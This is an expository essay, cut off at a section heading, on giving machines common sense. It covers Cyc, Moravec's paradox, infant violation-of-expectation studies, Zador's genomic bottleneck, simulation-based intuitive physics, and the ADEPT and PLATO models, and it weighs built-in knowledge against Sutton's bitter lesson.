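# Teaching machines common sense through simulated environments

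## What common sense is, and what evolution contributes to it

Common sense is everyday knowledge of how objects, places and people behave, which most people share and rarely state. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have tried to give it to machines since the 1950s. Some now propose letting software agents acquire it in a simulated environment, a computed world in which an agent acts and perceives the results. A young animal acquires part of its common sense in a somewhat similar way, by moving about in the real world. But the animal does not start from nothing, and much of the disagreement in this field is about how much that matters.

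*Dark, Beyond Deep* (Zhu, Gao et al., 2020) illustrates common sense with a picture of a kitchen that shows a person, a kettle, an upside-down ketchup bottle and a dog that seems to hang in midair. Anyone who looks at it knows that water is about to come out of the kettle, though no water is visible. They also know that somebody turned the bottle over so that gravity would bring the ketchup to the opening, and that there must be a glass table under the dog, because something has to support it. We can add that the cups in the closed cupboard are still there, that the table will not fit in the drawer, and that whoever came in through the door can leave by it without working out a route. The person with the kettle probably wants a hot drink, does not want to scald the dog, and would step back if it jumped down. People in the room would take all of this for granted and not think to mention it.

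Gunning's *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper* (2018), written for DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, divides this background knowledge into three parts. *Intuitive physics* is the ability to anticipate how ordinary objects move, fall, collide and persist, without using formal physics. People use it to judge at once whether an elephant can fit through a doorway. *Intuitive psychology* is the ability to explain and anticipate what others do from their goals, their beliefs and the effort an action takes. The third part is the plain facts an average adult knows, such as that canyons stay where they are, which is why "I saw the Grand Canyon flying to New York" confuses nobody. Knowing one's way around a place belongs with the first two parts, and Gunning lists it with objects and agents among the things children master early.

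In practice the parts work together. *Common Sense Comes Closer to Computers* (Quanta Magazine, 2020) tells a story about a man who went to a restaurant, ordered a steak and left a big tip. When asked what the man ate, people answer "steak" without noticing that the story never mentions eating. The answer takes some facts about restaurants and some psychology (people who order food generally want it, and those who tip well have usually had it).

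Evolution can have contributed to only some of common sense, because natural selection works on what stays true for thousands of generations. Unsupported objects have fallen and predators have chased prey for far longer than that, so an inherited head start in learning about objects, places and other agents is at least plausible. Restaurants are too recent for people to have inherited any knowledge of tipping.

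### Why machines lacked it

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, brought the problem to the field's attention with *Programs with Common Sense* (1959), a paper he had read at a conference in Teddington, England, in December 1958. He proposed stating what a program knows as sentences of formal logic and letting it deduce what to do. In one of his examples, a man at his desk wants to be at the airport. From sentences about where the desk, the car and the airport are, and about walking and driving, the program should deduce that he walks to the car and drives to the airport. The deduction is easy, but somebody has to supply the sentences, and there turned out to be no obvious limit to how many are needed.

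The largest attempt to supply them is Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984 to encode the unstated knowledge behind 400 encyclopedia articles. Lenat (1995) gives examples: you have to be awake to eat; you cannot remember events that have not happened yet; half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. No textbook or encyclopedia prints such things, even for children, and saying them to another adult would confuse or insult them. So Lenat's staff wrote them by hand for decades. Yuxi Liu, in *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), puts the total at about 30 million assertions, $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work, and judges that the project failed.

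Attempts to write common sense as logical rules faced two main difficulties. The first is that every rule has exceptions, and the exceptions have exceptions. For example, if it is raining and I go outside, I will get wet, unless I am standing under something. The second is brittleness, because logic needs symbols with precise boundaries and ordinary concepts do not have them. In an example from Quanta Magazine, a waiter's question "Are you still working on that?" means something quite different to a diner than to a cook. Gunning adds that a large store of hand-made symbols becomes too complex for its own developers to understand and use.

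Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, defend Cyc on the grounds that when a system deduces its answers from explicit statements, anyone can inspect each step and check where each statement came from. They recommend combining such a system with a language model, which does not allow these checks. Lenat was defending his life's work, but Gary Marcus had earlier found, in a 2015 review with Ernest Davis, that Cyc had had little impact on AI research. Their defence concerns the reliability of reasoning once a system has the knowledge, and does not address how to get that knowledge.

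Learning from text did not look like a solution at first either. In 2019 Marcus gave GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, a sentence that described stacking logs in a fireplace and dropping matches on them, and ended with "you typically start a …". GPT-2 completed it with "ick". By then, Yejin Choi and her collaborators had already built COMET by further training an earlier model of the same kind on a hand-collected store of everyday inferences. Human raters found 77.5% of COMET's new inferences plausible, against 86% for inferences that people had written. Both systems are now outdated, and later language models complete the fireplace sentence easily. But COMET was an early demonstration that a network could fill gaps in a store of common sense that were too tedious to fill by hand.

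Perception and movement were a separate problem. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, wrote in 1988 that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and mobility. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years and are so good at it that it feels effortless, whereas abstract thought is recent and people find it hard because they are bad at it. Moravec (1980), in *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World*, had already noted that intelligence seems to arise in animals that move. Most molluscs are slow, nearly blind and not very intelligent, but their relatives the octopus and the squid evolved to move fast and have good eyes and large brains. The last common ancestor of these animals and mammals was something like a worm with a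 few neurons.

Another, simpler explanation is that early robots failed at seeing partly because it takes a lot of computing power. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, estimated that matching the human retina alone takes over 1,000 million instructions per second, while the computers in research robots had run at about one million per second for decades.

Researchers often repeat Moravec's observation, known as Moravec's paradox, but Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, objects that nobody has tested it. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as tic-tac-toe, and many are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. He argues that AI researchers find neither kind interesting, and that leaving them out makes the remaining tasks look like a paradox whether or not there is one. He adds that computer vision, long a standard example of a task that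 is hard for machines, became tractable around 2012 through methods whose basic ideas dated from the 1980s. This seems to be a sound criticism of using the paradox to make forecasts. Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation, because reasoning may not be a separate skill and may depend on evolutionarily older abilities. If anything, that makes the older abilities more important. The narrower claim that animals have perceptual and motor skills they did not learn does not depend on the paradox, and the evidence for it comes from biology.

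### Two timescales of learning

*A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) describes an animal's abilities as the product of two nested processes. The outer process is natural selection, which runs over generations and whose only signal is how many offspring an individual leaves. The inner process is learning, which runs within a single life and draws only on that individual's experience. Both extract regularities from the world. Natural selection is very slow, but it has drawn on the lives of an enormous number of individuals.

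Which loop should supply an ability depends on how fast the surroundings change. Suppose one species performs at 98% of its adult level at birth, and a rival at 50%, needing a month to catch up. If both reach the same level, the first wins because more of its young survive that month and it breeds sooner. The second can still win if learning takes it to a higher level, as may happen where the surroundings change within a lifetime. A fruit-eating animal could inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the groves are. Often both loops contribute to one ability. Rats have *place cells*, neurons that fire when the animal is in a particular spot, and a map made of these cells appears the first time a pup explores outside the nest. Rats inherit the readiness to make such maps but have to learn each one.

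What the outer loop hands to the inner one is, in the vocabulary of machine learning, an *inductive bias*: whatever makes a learner prefer some conclusions to others before, or beyond, the evidence it has seen. Zador uses the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people continue it with 10. The formula

2n + c(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)

also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for n = 1 to 4, whatever number one picks for c, because the second term is zero at each of those points. At n = 5 it gives 10 + 24c. With c = 0 the next number is 10, and with c = 4/3 it is 42. The four observations cannot decide between them. A learner that answers 10 does so because it prefers straight lines, and it had that preference before it saw any numbers. No learner can do without some such preference. A mathematical result known as the no-free-lunch theorem establishes that any learning method, however clever, will do badly on some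 possible body of data. A bias is useful when it happens to suit the world the learner is in, and a history of selection in that world is one way of getting a bias that suits.

An artificial neural network that starts from random settings has had no outer loop (evolution), so its training has to accomplish what evolution and learning accomplish together in animals. Zador therefore suggests, half seriously, that "supervised learning" (training on examples labelled with the right answer) could be called "supervised evolution". His larger claim, that most animal behaviour is innate, is disputed, but the two-loop picture does not depend on it. That picture makes the engineering problem fairly clear. Engineers must either find a substitute for the outer loop or make the inner loop (learning) work without one.

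### How to find out what an infant expects

Babies cannot say what they take for granted, so developmental psychologists use the *violation-of-expectation test*, which compares an observer's surprise at a possible event with their surprise at a matched impossible one. The best-known example is an experiment with five-month-old infants, published in 1985 by Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman.

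1. The infant watches a screen, hinged along its bottom edge, swing back and forth through a half circle like a drawbridge, until it loses interest and looks away.
2. The experimenter puts a box behind the screen, in its path. As the screen rises it hides the box.
3. In the possible event the screen stops where it would meet the box. In the impossible event it swings through the whole half circle, as though the box had gone.
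4. An observer times how long the infant looks at each.

The infants looked longer at the impossible event, even though it repeated the full swing they had just grown tired of watching, so novelty does not explain their preference. They showed no such preference when no box stood in the way. Baillargeon and her colleagues concluded that five-month-olds know that a hidden object still exists and that a solid screen cannot pass through it. Such results are the main evidence for the core knowledge hypothesis, that infants begin with a few specialised systems for such things as objects and agents.

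Researchers dispute how much a longer look can show. Marshall Haith argued in 1998 that it shows only that an infant can tell two displays apart, and that inferring reasoning from it goes well beyond the data. Susan Rivera, Ann Wakeley and Jonas Langer reported a year later that infants looked longer at the full swing even when nothing made it impossible, perhaps because there is more movement to look at. Cara Cashon and Leslie Cohen pointed out in 2000 that infants who are not yet thoroughly bored tend to prefer what is familiar, and in the drawbridge experiment the familiar movement is the impossible one. Defenders of the reasoning interpretation reply that similar results turn up in different displays, where a liking for movement cannot explain them. That reply has some force, though it has to hold for each display. Even if infants do reason about what they see, a five-month-old has lived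 for some 13 million seconds and may have learned the ability rather than inherited it.

Gunning describes work at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in which researchers trained networks on rendered videos of simple block scenes and then gave them the same test. Instead of looking time, the experimenter can measure prediction error, the difference between what the network predicted and what came next. This removes the doubt about what a look means, but the two events may still differ in some irrelevant way, such as the amount of movement.

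### Simulators, policies and rewards

A floor-cleaning robot's *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that it uses to choose actions based on what it perceives, such as setting its wheel speeds based on camera images. Its *reward* is a number that scores what happens. The designers decide what to reward but don't specify how the robot should achieve it. In 2000, Moravec sketched such a scheme for household robots, with positive signals for finishing a job fast and keeping the batteries charged, and negative signals for breaking or hitting something. *Reinforcement learning* uses the reward to improve the policy. The robot tries something, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions that led to higher scores more likely. This process repeats, perhaps millions of times. The algorithm usually tries to increase the total reward over a period of time, so the policy can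 come to include a trip to the charger that brings no immediate reward.

A *simulator* is a program that computes what an agent would perceive next, given what it does. If the agent's policy outputs "turn left", the simulator computes the robot's new position, whether it has hit the table leg, and what its camera would now show. The policy then uses this information to choose the next action. Programmers can write the simulator's rules by hand, as in a game engine with equations for gravity and contact, or train a network on recorded data to predict what comes next. Gunning describes an early example of the first kind from Facebook, where researchers built small towers of blocks, some real and some in a 3D game engine, and trained a network on videos of the towers falling or standing until it could predict which would fall.

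Simulators are useful partly because they are fast. If one runs ten times faster than real time, and a laboratory runs a thousand copies at once, the agent collects about 27 years of experience in a day. Simulators are also cheaper and safer than real robots, since a simulated robot can fall down the stairs ten thousand times without hurting anyone. Customers are less tolerant of mistakes by real robots. Moravec recalls buyers who rejected robots that worked perfectly for a month and then rolled over an employee's feet. Simulators also give scientists more control. The experimenter decides everything the agent ever experiences, and so can remove one part of that experience and see which ability disappears, which no one could do with a child.

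Moravec expected a later generation of robots to learn by mental rehearsal in simulations. The simulations would cover physical properties (weight, texture, how to hold an object), cultural knowledge (what an object is for and where it belongs) and psychology (what people want and believe), which are roughly the three parts of common sense. He also expected that building the simulators and supplying their knowledge would take thousands of programmers, as well as robots sent out to gather experience.

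### Three positions and five questions

Researchers today disagree about where a machine's common sense should come from. Some would build in starting knowledge, so that a machine has expectations about objects, places and agents before it learns anything. Others would have agents acquire common sense over long or repeated lives in simulation, as animals do through evolution and childhood. A third group would have machines learn directly from the real world, using recordings of it and robots that act in it.

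They part on five questions:

1. Does common sense have to be inherited, or can enough experience take the place of inheritance?
2. Do physical skills learned in a simulator work in the real world, or does too much get lost in the move (the "sim-to-real gap")?
3. Can simulated people teach an agent social common sense?
4. How does the common sense that machines have today differ from that of humans?
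5. Does training in simulation make an agent's behaviour safe and predictable once it is outside?

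## The case for building in the starting knowledge

The researchers who favour building starting knowledge into machines come from several fields. Elizabeth Spelke, one of the psychologists behind the drawbridge experiment, studies what infants expect. Joshua Tenenbaum, Tomer Ullman and Brenden Lake write computer models of how people think. Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, and Anthony Zador is a neuroscientist. Despite many differences, they agree that children learn fast because they already have some idea of what there is to learn about. A machine without such an idea would probably need far more data, and it may pick up patterns that hold only in that data. Zador cites a system for answering questions about pictures that needed more than ten million labelled examples. A child who asked a question every second, day and night, would take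 nearly four months to receive as many answers.

### Core knowledge

In the core knowledge hypothesis, Spelke usually lists specialised systems for objects, agents, places, number and social partners. Each system works from a few principles rather than a store of facts. The principles for objects are that a thing moves as a connected whole, travels along an unbroken path without passing through other things, and pushes other things only by touching them. The system for agents treats people and animals as having goals and taking reasonably direct routes to them. The system for places uses the layout of the surroundings, such as the distances and directions of walls, and the system for number roughly compares amounts.

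The object system gives a child a way to divide a scene into things and expectations that apply to all of them, even before the child knows what a cup is. The child does not need to find out separately that cups, spoons and toy cars still exist when covered with a cloth. Learning then adds detail to these expectations. According to *Human's Intuitive Mental Models as a Source of Realistic Artificial Intelligence*, infants of about six months already have different expectations for rigid things, soft things and liquids, and they learn early that a liquid can get through some barriers that stop a solid.

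Some of the best evidence for separate systems comes from what infants get wrong. If infants of 10 to 12 months watch someone put crackers one at a time into two boxes, they crawl to a box with three rather than a box with two. They show no preference between four and two. A general-purpose learner should find four against two easier than three against two, since the difference is larger. The usual explanation is that the object system can follow about three things at once and fails at four. With large arrays of dots, the limit depends instead on the ratio. Six-month-olds can tell 8 from 16 but not 8 from 12. It is hard to see why one all-purpose learning mechanism would have both limits.

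This is evidence about how infants' knowledge is organised, but it does not show that the knowledge is innate, because these infants, like those in the drawbridge experiment, were old enough to have learned it. *Modeling Expectation Violation in Intuitive Physics with Coarse Probabilistic Object Representations* (2019), by Smith, Mei and colleagues including Spelke, Tenenbaum and Ullman, cautiously describes the expectations as "early developing or possibly innate". Experiments on newly hatched chicks test the question of origin more directly. The claim for engineers is that a machine that represents objects from the start will learn about the physical world better than one that does not, and this claim does not depend on whether infants' knowledge is innate.

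### Zador's argument from the genome

Zador argues for inherited knowledge from biology, and his argument has four steps.

1. Many animals function too soon after birth for learning to explain it. A colt walks within hours, and a spider is ready to hunt as soon as it hatches.
2. Whatever they have not learned must come from the genome.
3. In an animal with a large brain, the genome is too small to list the brain's connections.
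4. So the genome must carry compressed rules for wiring a brain, and those rules must be good enough to produce working behaviour.

Zador uses deer mice as an example of innate behavior. Closely related species dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity. When a mother of one species fosters pups of another, the pups grow up to dig burrows like those of their biological parents, even though they never watched those parents dig.

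The third step is arithmetic. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 10³ connections each, so there are about 10¹⁴ connections. To say which neuron a connection leads to, one has to pick it out of 10¹¹, which takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. The whole list therefore needs

10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits.

The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ nucleotides. Each is one of four kinds and so holds two bits, for a total of 6 × 10⁹ bits, or a little under a gigabyte. A list of the brain's connections would be some 600,000 times too long to fit. Zador puts the shortfall at at least six orders of magnitude, which is fair given that much of the genome is used for other things. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, so its genome could easily list them all, and in practice the wiring is nearly the same in every worm of an inbred strain.

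Zador calls the shortage of space in the genome the *genomic bottleneck*, and suggests that it benefits animals. Rules that must be short cannot record the accidents of one ancestor's life, so they tend to be general. Machine-learning researchers call a constraint with this effect a regulariser. In support, he notes that the marbled lungfish's genome is more than 40 times the size of ours, so ours could have been larger. But I would not put much weight on genome size, because much of the lungfish's extra DNA is repetitive.

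The weak point in the argument is the last step, because a short rule can produce a complicated brain without containing any knowledge of the world. One of Zador's own examples of a short rule is to find the network that plays Go as well as possible given the rules of the game, which is an instruction to learn. So the bottleneck alone doesn't rule out animals that inherit little more than a very good way of learning, and the argument for inherited knowledge rests mainly on how early animals become competent. That evidence is strongest for spiders and colts and weakest for people, whom Zador describes as outliers in how long they spend learning.

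### Squeezing a network through a bottleneck

Five years later, Zador's group tested whether the idea works in artificial networks. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) uses a large network, representing the brain, to do the task and a small network, representing the genome, only to generate the large network's connections. Each neuron in the large network has a tag of about ten binary digits, loosely modelled on the molecules real neurons use to recognise one another. The small network takes the tags of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair of neurons produces the whole large network.

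Training alternates between a large network and a small one. The large network practises its task for a while, then the small network learns to reproduce the resulting connections as well as it can. This imperfect copy becomes the large network's starting point for the next round. After 500 rounds, the researchers used the small network to generate a new large network and tested it without further training.

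On handwritten digits, a small network with 1,973 parameters generated the connections of a large one with 636,010, a 322-fold compression. The large network recognised 94% of the digits before any training of its own, against 98% for a fully trained network and 10% for guessing. At 1,038-fold compression it still recognised 79%. Shuffling the generated connections reduced performance to chance, so the exact pattern of connections mattered, not just their general range of strengths. On small colour photographs of cats, aeroplanes and other things, a network compressed 92-fold recognised 76% before training, against 89% after full training.

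These are impressive starting points, but from there the networks improved only as fast as an ordinary network that had reached the same score. The compressed digit-reader also did not help with recognising items of clothing, a new task in the same format. It learned this slightly more slowly than a network with random settings, as though it first had to unlearn the digits. The photograph network transferred better. When Shuvaev and colleagues moved it to reading house numbers, the compressed version helped as much as the full one, though it passed on 92 times fewer parameters. When they transferred only the earliest layers, which pick out simple visual features, the compressed version helped more than the full one.

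They also tried a simulated running animal, which earns reward for moving forward fast. Ordinary training often produced a runner that tumbled on its head or slid along on its back. With a network compressed about fivefold, the animal ran normally from its first attempt. When the researchers raised gravity by half, both kinds of runner did badly at first, but the compressed one recovered much faster than the uncompressed one, which first had to unlearn its tumbling or sliding.

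A small "genome" can carry a skill, and compressing the skill to fit can remove some solutions that work only by accident. The experiment does not save any data overall, because the small network was trained on the same tasks. It also returns what each generation learned directly to the genome, which the researchers acknowledge natural selection cannot do. Recognising digits is also a long way from common sense, and engineers who wanted a genome for everyday physics would still need a source of experience to distil it from.

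### A physics engine in the head

Zador's argument leaves open what form knowledge of the physical world might take. In *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding* (2013), Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum proposed that people have something like a video game's physics engine, the part of the program that works out how things fall and collide. On this account, when somebody looks at a stack of dishes and sees that it will topple, their brain is running a rough simulation of how the dishes will move.

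1. It forms a three-dimensional model of the scene, with the objects' shapes, positions and approximate weights.
2. It makes several versions of the model, with each object moved slightly, because eyesight is not exact. It may add a small push, since somebody could bump the table.
3. It runs each version forward in short steps, using simple rules for gravity, friction and collision.
4. It combines the results into a judgement.

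Suppose you look at a tower of ten blocks and simulate ten versions of it in your head. If the tower falls in seven of them, you judge the chance that it will fall to be 0.7. The published model instead uses the average share of blocks that fall across all ten runs. If six of the ten blocks fall in each of the seven collapses, that average is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Either way, a tower that falls in more of the runs, and falls more completely, gets a higher score.

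To test this, the researchers showed 13 people 60 such towers, six times each, and asked them to rate on a seven-point scale whether each would fall. The model's predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect match. A version with no uncertainty, which simulated each tower exactly as it was, correlated at only 0.64. The uncertainty matters most for a tower that is barely balanced. Such a tower stands, but nearly every slightly shifted copy of it falls, so the model with uncertainty wrongly predicts that it will fall. People made the same mistake with one such tower, rating it among the least stable in the set.

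The same model also predicted other judgements with little adjustment. People's average guess at the direction of fall was within 45 degrees of the model's for 89% of towers. When some blocks were ten times heavier than others, a model that took account of weight correlated with people's ratings at 0.80, compared with 0.63 for one that ignored it. In the hardest test, people imagined a bump to a table with red and yellow blocks on it and said whether more red or yellow blocks would end up on the floor. The model's predictions correlated with their answers at 0.89 when the direction of the bump was unknown and 0.86 when an arrow showed it.

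People probably run only a few simulations for each judgement. Battaglia and colleagues estimated about three to seven, based on how much individual answers varied. If the true chance of an outcome is 0.7, an estimate from five simulations has a typical error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 5), or about 0.2, which is good enough for deciding where to put a cup.

On an older view, people instead use rules of thumb from past experience. *Object geometry serves humans' intuitive physics of stability* (2024) gives the example that after seeing a half-supported cup fall off a table, we expect a half-supported plate to fall too. Battaglia and colleagues tried to predict people's ratings from combinations of visible features, such as the height of the tower, but simulation consistently predicted them better. That counts against the features they tried, though someone could always propose better ones. Brain imaging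 provides some independent support for simulation. *Invariant representation of physical stability in the human brain* (2022) reports that brain areas thought to handle physical reasoning respond more strongly to unstable scenes than to stable ones. We should expect this if those areas simulate what comes next, since in a stable scene there is nothing to simulate.

Physical common sense cannot consist only of simulation. If you lock a ring in a box and post the box to Leeds, you know the ring is still in the box without simulating the journey. The experiments also don't show where the engine comes from, because the participants were adults. Practice during the experiment made no measurable difference, but a lifetime of handling objects might have. The work gave engineers a specification for a system that represents objects, allows for uncertainty, and runs the scene forward.

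### ADEPT, with its physics written in

ADEPT (Smith et al., 2019) follows that specification closely and applies it to video. A learned component finds the objects in each frame, and a hand-coded component predicts what they will do.

The learned part of ADEPT describes objects very coarsely. It turns anything large and thin, typically a screen, into a slab, and everything else into an ellipsoid. A toy truck and a rabbit both become roughly egg-shaped. This loses a lot of detail, but it lets ADEPT follow an object it has never encountered. Young infants seem to do something similar, since they keep track of objects without noticing changes in shape.

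The hand-written part is a physics engine that tracks many guesses about the scene at once, including what is behind the screens. At each step it simulates every guess forward and compares the result with the new frame, then gives more weight to the guesses that fit and less to the others. The engine also allows a very small chance that an object will appear, vanish or change speed for no reason. Without this allowance, a single impossible event would eliminate every guess, and the engine could not continue.

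ADEPT's surprise score for a frame is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it assigned to that frame in advance. With natural logarithms, a frame with a probability of one half scores 0.7, and one with a probability of one in a thousand scores 6.9. A video's score is the highest score among its frames.

The 1,000 training videos were computer-generated scenes of moving objects, with no collisions or impossible events. For the test, the researchers made 1,512 videos in eight scenarios, mostly adapted from infant experiments. These included the drawbridge, objects that vanish behind screens, and a ball that ends up on the wrong side of a solid wall. The researchers counted how often the impossible video got a higher surprise score than a matched possible one. *Modeling Expectation Violation* reports that ADEPT was right in 79% of these comparisons, where guessing gives 50%. Three neural networks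 that worked on the image without representing objects scored 47%, 57% and 63%, and only ADEPT beat chance in every scenario. But one of the networks scored higher than ADEPT on the drawbridge, with 84% against 73% in the longer version, though the margins of error overlap.

Sixty adults rated a sample of the same videos, and ADEPT came close to their ratings in six of the eight scenarios. One of the two exceptions was the ball and the wall. In a failed example, ADEPT correctly saw the ball on the far side of the wall, only slightly away from where the physics engine had predicted it. The designers had built solidity into the engine but not into the step that compared the predicted and observed positions. That step measured the distance between them and ignored the wall in between, so ADEPT treated the difference as a small error of vision, whereas any person would have seen that the wall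 mattered and the distance didn't.

### PLATO, with only the objects given

ADEPT shows that built-in physics works, which is not very surprising. A more interesting question is how much built-in knowledge a model can do without. PLATO, which DeepMind published in 2022, starts with objects but learns its physics from video.

Each frame comes with a mask that marks which pixels belong to which object. PLATO compresses each object into a code of 16 numbers, and a second network predicts every object's next code from the codes so far and how the objects interact. PLATO has no built-in rules for gravity or solidity. It was trained on 300,000 short videos from a physics engine, in which simple shapes roll, fall, collide, slide down ramps and drop into containers.

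For comparison, DeepMind trained an unstructured version that compressed the whole scene into a single code. The comparison was fair because the unstructured version's code had 128 numbers, the same as PLATO's eight object codes combined, and its predictor had about four million more adjustable parameters than PLATO's.

DeepMind made the impossible videos by cutting up possible ones and joining the pieces wrongly, at a frame that both pieces shared, to rule out irrelevant differences between the two kinds. Both kinds contain the same frames, and even the same pairs of neighbouring frames, so a network can find the impossible one only if it keeps track of what happened earlier. The table gives the share of test sets in which the impossible videos produced the larger prediction error, where guessing would give 50%.

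| What the impossible videos violate | PLATO | Unstructured version |
|---|---|---|
| Objects move along unbroken paths | 89% | 71% |
| Moving objects change direction only as inertia allows | 73% | 69% |
| Objects do not go out of existence | 68% | 51% |
| Objects do not pass through one another | 72% | 50% |
| Objects keep properties such as their shape | 66% | 49% |

The unstructured version showed no detectable learning on the last three. PLATO's scores were well short of perfect, but it also did well, without retraining, on three kinds of video from the ADEPT test, which contained objects and movements it had never seen. It scored 97% on the longer drawbridge scenes. An untrained PLATO showed no effect, so the object codes were not enough without learning.

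PLATO became known for needing little data. It still clearly beat chance after training on 50,000 of the videos, which DeepMind equates to 28 hours of visual experience. That figure applies only to the network that predicts movement, which is the one the researchers trained on smaller sets. It also works out at two seconds per video, whereas DeepMind's estimate of 52 days for the full 300,000 works out at 15 seconds per video. At 15 seconds each, 50,000 videos come to nearly nine days, which is still little compared with an infant's first few months.

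A more serious limitation is that the masks came from the simulator, were always right, and matched each object from one frame to the next. An infant has to find and track objects from light on the retina, which may be the hardest part of the problem. Methods that do this without a simulator's masks existed by 2022, and DeepMind named combining them with PLATO as a next step.

The psychologist Susan Hespos, who wrote a commentary on the work, told Scientific American that "learning from experience goes far. But only so far." This is a reasonable reading of the unstructured version's results, but PLATO itself, which had objects built in, learned all its physics from experience. I think the comparison is good evidence for building in objects, at least with this much data, and evidence against needing to build in much more.

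### Tests in which the machine has to act

ADEPT and PLATO watch scenes but do not act in them. A child who knows that a toy is behind the sofa will also go round and get it, and DARPA's Machine Common Sense programme, described in Gunning's 2018 paper, aimed to test whether models could act on their knowledge in this way too. The programme was based on Spelke's core domains. Research teams were to build models whose understanding of objects, places and agents develops as a child's does from birth to 18 months, and separate evaluators were to test these models against milestones from developmental psychology.

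Gunning proposed three levels of test. At the lowest level, a system has to show the right expectations, as in the drawbridge experiment. At the next, it has to learn something new from a few experiences. At the highest, it has to solve a problem by acting. The evaluators built their scenes in a simulator of household rooms. In some scenes the system only watched and rated how plausible the events were, and in others it controlled an agent that had to find and fetch a ball. Fetching the ball involves both objects and places, because the agent has to remember that the ball still exists when it is out of sight and find a way round obstacles. The programme also covered intuitive psychology and funded work on walking robots.

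Acting is a better test than watching in one respect. A system can score well on a surprise test because of some quirk in how the videos were made, but it is difficult to fetch a hidden ball repeatedly without some memory of where it went. But a failure is harder to interpret when the agent has to act, because it may have lost track of the ball, or it may have known where the ball was and got stuck on a chair.

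### The bitter lesson

The best-known objection to building in knowledge comes from Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". Looking back over 70 years of AI, Sutton found that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had built in what they knew about the problem, which helped at first. As computers got faster, general methods of search and learning that relied less on human knowledge overtook the hand-made systems. Often the built-in knowledge had become an obstacle. He concluded that researchers should build in ways of discovering things and leave out what people have already discovered. Cyc is a good example of the approach he warned against.

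Zador's paper, from the same year, contains a partial answer. Convolutional networks, which were behind much of the progress in computer vision after 2012, have some knowledge of images built into their wiring. They apply the same small filters at every position in an image, so they do not need to learn to recognize a cat on the left separately from a cat on the right. For most of a decade, this structure grew more useful with scale. But around 2020, networks with less built-in knowledge of images began to match convolutional ones when given enough training data, which is the pattern Sutton described.

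A stronger reply is that evolution itself produced starting knowledge through a vast search by trial and error. On this view, the bitter lesson counts only against starting knowledge that engineers write by hand. The experiments of Shuvaev and colleagues fit this reply, since training produced their "genome". However, the reply concedes a good deal to people who want agents to grow up in simulation, because if search can find the starting knowledge, the natural next step is to run the search.

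PLATO provides the most direct evidence on when structure matters. In preliminary work, DeepMind trained both versions on videos much closer to the ones in the test, and the advantage of having objects became considerably smaller. So built-in objects help most when a system has to deal with events unlike those it trained on. A larger and more varied training set leaves fewer such events, which is presumably why scale so often makes built-in knowledge unnecessary. Whether scale will do the same for everyday physics depends on how many unfamiliar situations remain after training on as much data as anyone can collect, and a household robot will probably always meet some.

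Built-in knowledge also has a drawback, which grows as the knowledge gets more specific. ADEPT's engine has no liquids or cloth, and because ADEPT represents objects as ellipsoids, it cannot detect that a truck has turned into a rabbit. Somebody has to write more code to add each of these abilities, which was also the problem with Cyc. PLATO's assumption that scenes consist of objects is much more general, and PLATO could learn what the objects do from new videos. The bitter lesson therefore seems to me a good argument against writing the physics by hand, but a weaker one against starting with objects.

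### The programme in 2025 and 2026

Zador wrote in 2019 that artificial networks could not approach a four-year-old in language or reasoning. Language models have since done so without any inherited system for objects. He also thought that more scale would not give machines the abilities of a mouse or a spider, such as building a nest or stalking prey. Progress in language does not settle this second claim, because it is about physical skill.

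Work on the genomic bottleneck continues on a small scale. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a version in which the "genome" specifies a range of likely strengths for each connection instead of one fixed value, which is closer to how real brains develop. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) applies the idea to reservoirs, networks in which only the output connections learn and the rest keep their initial values. Reservoirs depend heavily on their initial wiring, so they are a sensible place to try inherited structure.

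Uddenberg, Kwak and Scholl (2026), in *Reconstructing mental representations of block towers*, report a previously unknown bias in how people remember block towers, related to the towers' physical stability. If stability affects how we remember a picture, it is probably part of how we see the picture in the first place, as we would expect from the physics-engine account.

In AI, general forms of structure have lasted better than specific ones. The transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, treats its input as a set of separate items and computes how each relates to the others. This is a mild bias of the same kind as PLATO's, but it doesn't specify what the items are. Hand-written physics engines are still widely used, but mostly to produce the data a system learns from, as with PLATO's training videos, rather than as part of the system that does the reasoning, as in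 ADEPT.

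## The case for letting agents grow up in simulation

Researchers who want agents to grow up in simulation propose to search for the starting knowledge instead of writing it by hand. A program would vary bodies, networks or learning rules and keep what works, as evolution does, and each agent would learn during its simulated life. Nobody would have to decide in advance what an agent should expect of objects. An agent that forgot about a ball whenever it rolled behind a sofa would keep losing the ball and score badly.

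Few projects combine evolution over generations with learning within a lifetime. Most train one network for an extremely long time and leave out evolution, in the hope that enough experience will make up for its absence. With either approach, simulated lives have to be varied enough to teach something general, and need little enough computation to run in very large numbers.

### Early versions

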